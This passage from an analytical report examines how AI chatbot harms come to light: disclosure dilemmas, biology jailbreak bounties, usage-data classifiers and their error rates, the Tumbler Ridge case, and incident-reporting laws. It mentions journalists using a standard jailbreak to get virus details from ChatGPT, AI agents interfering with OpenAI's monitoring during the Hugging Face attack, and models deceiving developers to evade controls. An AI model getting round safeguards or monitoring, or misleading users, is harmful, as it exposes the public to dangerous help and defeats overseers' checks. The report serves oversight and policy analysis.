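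The same mathematics applies in reverse when any one person can block publication. If publishing would do good (V = 1) and five people each have a veto, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them wrongly uses it. A finding about a chatbot can easily face several vetoes, from the scientist, a colleague, the scientist's employer, an editor and the company that holds a confidentiality agreement. Too little may then reach the public even if everyone has good intentions.

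Public probing is most likely to miss the dangers that take the most expertise to recognise, because few people can find them. A simple trick that thousands of people can discover will probably appear online, even if most of them act responsibly. A danger that only a handful of specialists can recognise may stay private for a long time, especially if most of them work for AI companies under contract.

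The model doesn't account for experts reading the same journals and talking to one another, which means their errors are not independent. It also leaves out the many finders who don't act for the common good. People who want attention may publish too readily, and people who plan an attack will not publish at all.

### What secrecy costs

In the late 1970s, staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* had to decide whether to publish how a hydrogen bomb works. They had pieced the mechanism together, though only four governments were thought to know it and each had kept it secret. They published it because they believed that secrecy let a small security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues use the case to illustrate unilateral action, but say it may be too soon to judge whether publishing was a mistake.

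*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper by Bostrom and colleagues, points out that they concede history does not clearly support their advice to hold back. Bostrom had already given some of the case against secrecy in his earlier paper, where he observes that rules restricting information have often served special interests, that clumsy suppression can make a secret more attractive, and that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing.

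AI companies have an interest in keeping such findings private, whether or not publication would be dangerous. A report that a chatbot helped plan a massacre could drive away its maker's customers and invite regulation. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, partly in response to what users had said in public, where the press could see it. A company that receives a private report can take its time or decide that a partial fix is enough, and only the person who sent the report will know.

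Esvelt worries that news articles could guide attackers, but hopes that publicity will push AI companies to strengthen their safeguards. He told the Times that the companies can't fix a problem unless an expert warns them about it. In 2023 he tried warning the government privately. He had asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a deadly virus, and put the unassembled biological components in test tubes, which a colleague took to a White House meeting. The officials saw how serious the problem was without the public learning how to repeat it. But nearly three years later, the Times used a standard way around ChatGPT's safeguards to get it to discuss details of the same virus.

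The Times published the names of the chatbots and the general nature of their answers, but withheld the most dangerous details. This put some pressure on the companies whose chatbots Esvelt had tested, but not on the company that hired Relman, because his contract kept its name out of the article.

### Private bounties for biology

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer specialists money to privately report dangerous faults in their models' biological safeguards. The bounties focus on universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards for many different questions.

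OpenAI (2026) turned its occasional biology bounties into an ongoing private programme in July 2026 and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Date of terms | 9 July 2026 | 16 March 2026 |
| Task | Defeat a set biosafety challenge with a universal jailbreak | Use a universal jailbreak to obtain detailed answers to a set of harmful questions |
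| Highest reward | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| Entry | By application | By application |
| Confidentiality | Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement | Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement |

Anthropic lets participants reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need its express permission to disclose the test questions, information about the models, or any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. Anthropic may publish whatever they submit. OpenAI's July announcement does not explain what its agreement covers, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the round that led to the current programme, applied the agreement to all prompts, answers, findings and communications. OpenAI (2025) used the same wording for an earlier round.

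Some of these rules have good reasons behind them. A published jailbreak could help people attack other companies' models, and the test questions are a list of things an attacker might want to know. The programmes also give biologists a reason to look for faults and a safe place to report them. Unlike a post on social media, a bounty report gives the details only to people who can fix the fault.

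But a bounty program requires participants to promise not to disclose findings they could otherwise have made public. Anthropic's published terms set no date after which a participant may speak, unlike the usual arrangement in software security. A finder who thinks the fix is too weak is in the same position as Relman. The company decides how serious the finding is, how much to pay for it and whether anyone else hears about it.

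The bounties are also a poor test of dangers that the company did not think of, because participants have to defeat the safeguards on questions the company has chosen. Relman was alarmed partly because the chatbot offered him things he hadn't asked for. Someone who noticed the same behaviour without finding a universal jailbreak might not qualify for the main prize, although OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial successes.

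### Safe harbour and coordinated disclosure

Researchers who don't join a bounty may worry about how the company will react. A biologist who tests whether a chatbot will help with a weapon has to ask the same questions as someone who wants to build one, and the company sees only the questions. OpenAI suspended the accounts in the Journal's report, but published coverage does not establish how many, if any, belonged to people testing the safeguards.

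*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) describes researchers who feared that testing AI systems, or publishing what they found, would lead to suspended accounts or legal action. It proposes a safe harbour, in which companies promise not to sue or ban people who test their systems in good faith. Some companies already gave selected researchers access, but the paper describes this access as a poor substitute because the programmes were underfunded, represented few communities and lacked independence from the companies.

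A safe harbour would help most with faults that are safe to publish. It would not have persuaded Esvelt to release his most dangerous chats, since he was not keeping quiet to protect himself. It also would not protect the anonymous scientist from his own profession. It is also hard to define who should be covered. If everyone who claimed to be a researcher were covered, attackers would make that claim too, but requiring researchers to register first would again let the company choose who could test its product.

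*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, sets out a broader plan based on a 2025 paper with 34 authors. The plan would protect researchers who follow published rules of conduct and give them a standard form for reporting faults. The form would record the system involved, when the fault occurred, how to reproduce it and which policy it violated. For faulty outputs, Longpre and Appel also recommend stating how often the fault appears, which a screenshot cannot show. Researchers could submit reports anonymously and still discuss them with the company.

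The reports would go to a new Disclosure Coordination Center. Longpre and Appel point out that the same fault often affects several companies' models, but researchers may tell only one company or none. The center would pass each report to all the developers, hosting services and government agencies that needed it, and eventually to the public. For sensitive faults, it would decide how long to delay publication and consider requests to extend the delay. This is a form of coordinated disclosure, in which a finder privately tells a system's maker about a flaw and publishes later or in part.

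The centre could reduce both errors that Bostrom and colleagues describe. The least cautious finder would have less reason to publish alone, and a company could ask for more time but could not keep a report secret forever. This would work only if finders trusted the centre and companies accepted its deadlines. The centre would also hold a large collection of dangerous methods, so a thief or a dishonest employee could do great damage. No delay makes working instructions for a weapon safe to publish, so for biology the centre would have to publish summaries that permanently omit them.

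### What outsiders can check

Anyone can read the terms of a bounty or watch a chatbot refuse a worrying question, but neither reveals much about how well the safeguards work. If a company pays no bounties for six months, its model may be secure, but it's also possible that too few specialists tested it or that the company judged their findings unimportant. OpenAI's higher reward may mean that jailbreaks have become harder to find or that they worry the company more.

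Outsiders also lack a common scale for how severe a jailbreak is. When Anthropic proposed a way to rate jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model, it acknowledged that the industry had no agreed framework for describing their severity. If two companies each announce that they have fixed a serious jailbreak, readers cannot tell whether the two were equally dangerous.

Independent reviewers can partly replace public evidence. Readers of the Times could not see the most dangerous passages, but they knew who had judged some of the transcripts and could weigh those experts' disagreements. The Journal's account relies on unnamed reviewers, so readers have to trust the newspaper's sources about both the conversations and the verdict.

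Another approach is to keep the questions secret and publish the scores. The Times mentions a report that found Google's latest model worse than its leading competitors at refusing high-risk biological requests. Suppose an independent laboratory put the same 300 secret questions to every chatbot, and one chatbot gave no harmful answers. By the rule of three, the laboratory could be 95% confident that this chatbot would answer fewer than about 1% of similar questions harmfully. The public could compare chatbots without helping attackers very much. But the scores would not apply to other kinds of questions, and a chatbot could get a perfect score by refusing to discuss biology with anybody, including doctors.

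A finder can also prove that a report existed by a certain date without revealing its contents. Software can turn any document into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. If the finder posts the hash now and the report comes out later, readers can recompute the hash and confirm that the finder had the report when the hash was posted. If the finder could also show when the company received the report, readers could measure how long the company took to respond. Readers could not tell from the hash whether the finding was correct or dangerous. A second expert would have to test the same product to establish that, and in Relman's case only he, the product's maker and anyone they have told know which product it is.

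## What providers can see in their usage data

A chatbot's provider can search its usage data, meaning conversation logs and account signals, for problems that users never recognised or never reported. For example, a man who comes to believe that a chatbot has uncovered a plot against him is unlikely to report this as a fault, but the provider may still have the whole conversation.

Providers can't have people read millions of private conversations a day, but they can have a language model sort a sample and then publish the totals. Those totals depend on how the company defines the problem it is counting and how often the model sorts conversations correctly.

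### From conversations to a rate

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) explain how they produced such figures for Anthropic's Claude. They wanted to measure "situational disempowerment", in which a person has inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that are not really their own, or acts against their own values.

The study started with a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Unlike in public posts, a dull conversation was as likely to be included as a shocking one.

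A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then removed conversations with almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. That left 110,233, about 7% of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe for three risks: that Claude would distort the user's view of reality, make value judgments for them, or take over decisions that depend on their values. Written instructions defined each level. For example, the risk to the user's view of reality was mild if Claude left a mistaken statistic uncorrected and severe if it confirmed a delusion about a government plot. Opus also rated four circumstances that might make harm more likely, including emotional attachment and vulnerability.

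These ratings describe potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows what somebody later believed or did. Where the potential was at least moderate, Opus also looked for signs of "actualised" harm, such as a user acting on a false belief, or sending a message that Claude wrote and then regretting it.

To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings to compare. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a model that always answered "mild" would come within one level of every rating except "severe". The researchers did include extra severe cases, which such a model would miss.

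They also tested the small model that did the screening. It wrongly removed 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. But the test used conversations that users had chosen to rate. The small model removed 78% of those and 93% of the main sample, so the share it wrongly removed from the main sample may be different.

To protect privacy, the researchers used Clio, a tool for studying conversations without reading them. A model describes each conversation in general terms, software groups similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group without quoting anyone. The researchers learned from these summaries that about 50 users had adopted various conspiracy theories and false beliefs. They warn that the summaries did not always match the conversations.

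The last step is to multiply the rates by the number of conversations that people have.

| What Opus looked for | Share of conversations | In 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability of the user | About 1 in 300 | About 300,000 |
| Severe potential to distort reality | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Actualised distortion of reality | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Actualised distortion of actions | 0.018% | 18,000 |

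Sharma and colleagues chose 100 million conversations a day as a cautious figure for a large chatbot, and it is not Claude's actual traffic. The rates could also be quite different for ChatGPT, which has different users and behaves differently, so 48,000 a day is only a rough guide to scale.

### What the logs revealed that users did not

Most users with actualised distortions of reality still believed them at the end of the conversation. Some had already ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. They had no reason to complain, and as a group they gave Claude a thumbs-up more often than other users. Neither public posts nor user ratings would have revealed these cases.

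Sharma and colleagues also found that about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Because software accounted for around 40% of all conversations, an average for the whole service would greatly understate the risk in conversations about relationships.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose, particularly from about June 2025, but they could not establish why. Claude may have changed, or people may have become more willing to confide in it. Better models may also have made fewer simple mistakes, so fewer people left ratings about those and personal conversations became a larger share of the rated ones. Anthropic had not kept ordinary conversations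 long enough to settle the question.

### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI published its own estimates on 27 October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so even tiny percentages represented large numbers of people.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
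| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap because one person can show several signs. The user figure counts only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and thoughts of suicide.

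These percentages are not comparable with Anthropic's. If someone has 20 conversations in a week and mentions suicide in one, OpenAI counts one user, while a study of conversations would count one conversation in 20. OpenAI also counted people who seemed to be in trouble, regardless of what ChatGPT told them, while Anthropic's 0.048% counts conversations in which Claude seems to have helped to mislead someone. About 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so many ChatGPT users would show signs of suicidal thinking even if ChatGPT had no effect on them.

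OpenAI says that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory responses in real use by about 65% for suicide and self-harm and about 80% for emotional reliance. It does not give the rates before or after the update, so readers cannot tell how often ChatGPT responds badly in these conversations. A fall of 65% could take the rate from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%.

OpenAI does give absolute scores for a set of difficult test conversations. In the conversations about suicide, the updated model followed the company's rules 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary use. It is also uncertain what counts as a good response, since the clinicians who reviewed the answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

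OpenAI does not appear to have updated these estimates of how many users are affected. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the rate had stayed at 0.07%, about 630,000 of them would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, but OpenAI had warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed.

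Outsiders have checked some of the models' improvements. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 much safer than GPT-4o. Such tests show how a model responds to a simulated user, but not how many real users are in danger.

*“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study at one large medical centre, where 61% of the patients with "AI psychosis" were having their first episode of psychosis. Unlike OpenAI, doctors can examine patients and talk to their families. But a hospital sees only people who come for treatment, so its records cannot confirm or refute the 0.07% figure.

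### Why rare problems are hard to count

Suppose 0.05% of conversations contain a certain problem. A classifier flags 90% of the conversations with the problem (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99.9% of the rest (its specificity). In a million conversations, 500 have the problem and the classifier flags 450 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,500, or about 1,000. So only about 31% of its 1,450 flags are correct.

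A company that published the share of flagged conversations would report 0.145%, nearly three times the true rate. It can correct for the classifier's errors if it knows how common they are:

**true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

In the example, this gives 0.00045 ÷ 0.899, or 0.05%. But the company needs an extremely precise figure for the specificity. The next table shows what happens if it assumes 99.9% and the true value is slightly different.

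| Actual specificity | Flags per million conversations | Share of flags that are right | Company's estimate of the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.95% | 950 | 47% | Below zero |
| 99.9% | 1,450 | 31% | 0.05% |
| 99.8% | 2,450 | 18% | 0.16% |

By the rule of three, a company would have to check 6,000 problem-free conversations and find no false alarms to be 95% confident that specificity was above 99.95%. False alarms also make improvements harder to see. If the problem in the example became half as common, the flagged share would fall only from 0.145% to 0.122%.

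Anthropic's classifier must have been more specific than the one in the example. It found actualised distortion of reality in only 0.048% of conversations, so even if every flag was wrong, false alarms made up at most 0.048% of conversations. But we can't tell from this how many of its roughly 720 flags were right. Sharma and colleagues had only a handful of real examples to refine the classifier on. They argue that if it were prone to false alarms, they would have seen many while searching a larger set of conversations for those examples. This makes a very large number of false alarms unlikely, but 360 among 1.5 million conversations would make half the flags wrong.

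When a company publishes only the flagged share, readers can calculate how much the errors might matter:

**true rate = flagged share × share of flags that are right ÷ share of real cases flagged**

If 30% of the flags were right and the classifier caught 90% of real cases, the true rate would be 0.016%. If 90% of the flags were right and it caught 30% of real cases, the rate would be 0.144%. At 100 million conversations a day, those rates would mean 16,000 and 144,000 cases a day. Anthropic's 95% confidence interval, 0.045% to 0.052%, is much narrower because it accounts only for random sampling error. The researchers think their figure is probably too low, since many users never return to say what happened, but they warn against treating it as precise.

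OpenAI describes the same difficulty in a footnote. It has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of these conversations, but it does not say how many. Classifiers can also be too lenient. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block harmful content because a classifier underestimated how serious it was.

### What the logs leave out

Even a perfect classifier could detect only what appears in the conversation. If a user sends a message that Claude wrote, loses a friend over it and never tells Claude, the researchers cannot count the harm. They also studied each conversation separately, so they could not see a person's habits change over several months. OpenAI has tried to recognise danger that builds up over time, but acknowledges in *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* that the signs can be subtle, spread across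 many messages or buried in ordinary ones.

The classifier may also make the same mistakes as the chatbot. If both have learned the same wrong deadline for returning a tenant's deposit, for example, the classifier will rate the wrong answer as accurate. Anthropic used a Claude model to judge other Claude models, and about 13% of the conversations involved the model that did the judging. A second judge from another company could catch mistakes specific to Claude, but probably not mistakes that both companies' models had learned from the same websites.

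A company can count something in its usage data only after somebody has defined it. OpenAI had long tested new models for their handling of suicide and self-harm, but it did not announce that it would add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests until October 2025, months after newspapers and forums had described users' delusions. Grouping similar conversations can reveal patterns nobody was looking for. Sharma and colleagues searched for users who treated Claude as their master, and also found users who made Claude call *them* master. But they could find such patterns only in conversations that had passed the screening. The screening also removed users who showed malicious intent, so anyone who openly sought a poison to harm someone should not appear in the results.

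Some conversations never enter the logs. The study covered only consumer accounts, and providers have no stored conversations to sample from businesses with zero-data-retention contracts. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, normally receive no record of how people use them. People who do not want a company to analyse their conversations can switch to such a model, so the missing users may differ from those in the sample.

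### A banned account in Tumbler Ridge

Sometimes a company recognises a danger in its logs and the public does not hear of it. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations describing gun violence scenarios, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic. Employees reviewed the account, and OpenAI considered informing the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. AJC's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026) reports that OpenAI refers users to the police when there is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The company banned the account but did not tell the police, because it did not find credible or imminent planning.

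On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old stepbrother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. The public learned of the banned account about ten days later from Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) and other reports. In lawsuits described in WTOP News' *Families of Canada school shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026), victims' families say they did not learn of it through any openness on OpenAI's part.

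She had kept using ChatGPT after the ban by opening a second account. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that British Columbia announced its own lawsuit on 21 September. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders refused. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, OpenAI's monitoring worked and the failure was its leaders' decision not to tell the police.

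British Columbia's attorney general said that the province asked OpenAI for the conversations and OpenAI refused. By the time of the lawsuit, nobody had revealed what ChatGPT wrote. It may have encouraged her or tried to calm her down, so outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot was at fault. OpenAI has asked the American court to dismiss dozens of claims by victims and their families, arguing that the claims belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police, which the province's premier called "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI* mentions a police investigation and a coroner's inquest, which may reveal more.

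A lower threshold for calling the police would harm innocent users, which is easy to overlook in hindsight. Suppose one in 10 million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users is planning an attack, and a classifier catches all 90 of them while wrongly flagging only one in 100,000 other users. If OpenAI reported everyone flagged, the police would receive 9,000 false reports, or 100 for every real one. Some would concern novelists or people troubled by violent thoughts they would never act on. Human reviewers can remove many false alarms, but only by reading private conversations. To judge whether OpenAI's threshold was reasonable, outsiders would need to know how many similar accounts it had banned without telling anyone, and what their owners went on to do.

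### Figures that companies choose to publish

OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT on 7 October 2026. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break. Even with a low average, many teenagers could be heavy users, since 2% of every 10 million would be 200,000.

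OpenAI also reported that when ChatGPT reminded teenagers to take a break, they took one or ended the chat within five minutes nearly half the time. Some of them would have stopped anyway, so without a randomly chosen comparison group that received no reminders, the figure does not show whether the reminders work.

On the same day, Common Sense Media reported that ChatGPT's warnings to parents about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often arrived late or not at all. It had tested more than a dozen accounts. OpenAI replied that linking a parent's account to a teenager's can take hours, so much of the testing may have ended before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none had produced a timely alert. OpenAI could probably settle this by publishing when each test account became active.

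Companies sometimes publish unflattering findings about their chatbots, even though they have good reasons to publish figures that make them look safe. Anthropic, for example, reported that people tended to approve of conversations that might harm them, which raises awkward questions about training chatbots on users' ratings. It also released its classification instructions, so other companies can apply the same definitions to their own logs. Even then, readers would have to trust each company to draw a fair sample and report the result.

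### Other ways to learn about private conversations

Researchers can also study private conversations when users donate their chat logs. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes one such study, of delusional conversations. Donated logs cannot show how common a problem is, and although donors consent to the use of their own messages, the relatives and former partners they write about usually do not.

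Surveys can produce rates without anyone reading a conversation, cover every provider at once, and ask about life outside the chat. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, cites a panel of more than 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, of whom 13.1% had sought mental health advice from generative AI. Surveys are much less useful for rare problems. If 0.07% of respondents had signs of psychosis or mania, a survey of 1,000 people would probably include one such person or none. Respondents also cannot identify a belief as false while they still hold it.

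Courts can compel a company to hand over conversations, but this seriously intrudes on users' privacy. In May 2025, a federal court hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations even if users had deleted them. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) points out that this affected millions of people who had nothing to do with the case. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. In November the court ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper and other publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a judge upheld the order in January 2026.

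A random sample of that size could be very useful for checking prevalence. At Anthropic's rate of 0.048%, it would contain about 9,600 conversations with actualised distortion of reality. But the publishers obtained the logs to look for copied articles, and confidentiality rules limit what they can do with them. Even with names removed, someone who describes their job, town and illness may be easy to identify.

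Regulators can demand totals, which are less sensitive than transcripts. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The commission can also compare companies that would not share data with one another. But companies can report only the rates they have measured, and the public may wait years for the results. The commission began a similar inquiry into social media companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

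All of these methods except surveys work better when companies keep conversations for longer, but longer retention also gives thieves and careless employees more to expose. According to Mireshghallah and Li, Anthropic extended its retention period in 2025 from 30 days to five years for consumers who do not opt out of having their conversations used for training. Researchers could use such records to study changes that take years. But more than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok became public through shared links, according to the same paper. If people stop confiding in a chatbot because they fear exposure, its logs will also reveal less about the problems that matter most.

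Embedded evaluators may offer a better compromise. These are independent examiners who work inside a company and can inspect its logs without taking them off-site. They could draw their own sample, define their own categories and publish the totals. Their independence would depend on who chooses what they study. For example, OpenAI chose the week that METR and Redwood Research studied after the Hugging Face attack, and that week did not include the earlier warning signs.

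Evaluators would still have to read some private conversations. By reading 400 randomly chosen flagged conversations, they could estimate the share that were correctly flagged to within about five percentage points. Finding the cases that a classifier missed would take far more reading. In the example with 90% sensitivity, the classifier misses 50 cases in a million conversations, so an evaluator who read unflagged conversations at random would find about one case for every 20,000. Evaluators could narrow the search by running a second classifier and reading only the conversations on which the two disagreed, but they would overlook any case that both missed.

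## Whether mandatory incident reporting fills the gaps

A company that finds a problem in its usage data can usually decide whether to tell anyone. Incident-reporting laws limit that choice, but lawmakers wrote most of them with disasters in mind. In the United States, these are all state laws; no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, as Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) noted in September.

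### Who has to report what

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers anyone who has started to train a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

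Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

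The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or the equivalent of a crime such as murder or theft; or escape the control of its developer or user.

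News reports sometimes make the duty sound broader than it is. The Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) lists cyberattacks and unsafe behaviour by autonomous systems as examples of what companies must report, but most such events would not meet the definition.

Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act uses similar definitions and gives large developers 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois has enacted a law of the same kind, SB 315. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws and argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

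The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident much more broadly, as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report relevant information about such incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days after the company becomes aware that its model was involved, with ten days for a death.

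Article 73 sets similar deadlines for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or prioritises emergency patients. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so Article 73 will cover few systems before then.

California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators will have to report every year how often their chatbot referred users to a crisis service and how they respond to users' suicidal thoughts.

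| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Has applied since August 2025 |
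| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days | High-risk rules postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Once a year | In force since January 2026; first reports due in July 2027 |

### The failure classes and the legal definitions

A reporting duty can make a fault public only if the event meets the legal definition, the company knows about it, and the authority that receives the report publishes something. The next table applies these three conditions to a typical case from each failure class. The answers are judgments, since courts have had little chance to interpret the definitions.

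| Failure class | Does it meet SB 53's definition? | Does it meet the EU's definition? | Would the company know? | Would the public learn of it from a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and internal use | Only with injury, catastrophe or certain kinds of deception | Only if serious harm follows | Often, but sometimes weeks late | At most as part of an anonymous yearly total |
| Rare inputs | Almost never | Only if someone is seriously harmed | Seldom | No |
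| Plausible errors | No | Only if someone is seriously harmed | Seldom, because few users complain | No |
| Slow effects | No | Only in severe cases, where the cause is hard to establish | Probably only if it runs a trial | No |
| Private harm to vulnerable users | Not for a single death | Yes, if the chatbot contributed | Sometimes from its logs, often from a lawsuit | Usually from the lawsuit first |
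| Dangerous capabilities | Only after a catastrophe | Only after serious harm | Often, from testers and monitoring | No, unless the harm was already public |

SB 53 comes closest to covering agents, but even the attack on Hugging Face may not have met its definition of a reportable incident. The attack injured nobody, so it would count only if the damage exceeded $1 billion or if the agents' interference with OpenAI's monitoring met the test for deception. In a September order, Newsom asked for definitions that include "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack", Random Lengths News reported. This suggests that state officials doubted the existing definition was enough.

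Dangerous capabilities that have caused no harm also fall outside the definition. The chatbot that alarmed David Relman with its advice on a pathogen hurt nobody, so there was no incident to report. SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form. Google and OpenAI defended their chatbots' answers on much the same grounds. The law does require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. These summaries could show what the company tested before release, but not what users later obtained.

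Even when a company reports an incident, the public may learn very little. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so a journalist cannot request them. Cal OES must publish a yearly summary, but the summary can include only anonymised and combined information and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The EU's AI Office has no general duty to publish the reports it receives.

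### A suicide after long conversations

Suppose a 19-year-old tells a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts for six months, and the chatbot eventually discourages her from calling a crisis line. She dies by suicide. Her parents find the conversations and sue 224 days after her death, the average lag in the four cases described earlier.

SB 53 would not require the company to report her death. Nobody stole the model, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. The law does not define loss of control, so her parents could argue that the company had lost control of a chatbot that ignored its safety training. But that argument looks weak, because the company could still have corrected the chatbot or switched it off. The 24-hour deadline would not have helped her either, because it applies only to events that count as critical safety incidents. A company that sees one user in immediate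 danger has no duty under SB 53 to alert anyone.

In the EU, a single death can be a serious incident if the chatbot indirectly led to it. But the company can report the death only if it knows that the user died. Its classifiers might have flagged her messages, but when a user stops writing, the company cannot tell from its logs whether she has died, recovered or switched to another chatbot. If the company learned of her death from the lawsuit, it could report it on day 234, possibly ten days after newspapers covered the story, and still meet the Code's ten-day deadline.

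SB 243 deals with suicide directly, but it requires operators to count referrals, not deaths or failures. Suppose two chatbots each have 10,000 conversations in which a user expresses suicidal thoughts. One refers the user to a crisis service in 9,000 of them and the other in 1,000. From the reported counts alone, a reader could easily conclude that the second chatbot's users were in less danger. Readers would also need to know how many conversations called for a referral, which the law does not require operators to report.

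SB 243 lets injured users sue operators that break its rules. This gives them another way to go to court, but the same obstacles remain for people who are ashamed, unaware of the chatbot's role or unable to find a lawyer.

### A medical error repeated many times

Suppose a chatbot tells people that they can safely take ibuprofen with a common blood thinner, although the combination makes serious bleeding more likely. Over a year, 100,000 people follow the advice, and it causes a serious bleed in one in 1,000 of them, or 100 people.

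That is twice the number of injuries in SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, but the company would still not have to report them. The definition requires the injuries to come from a single incident, and these come from many separate conversations. The model must also have helped with a weapon, escaped control, or done something without oversight that would be a crime if a person did it. Wrong medical advice is none of these, so the company would not have to report it no matter how many people it killed.

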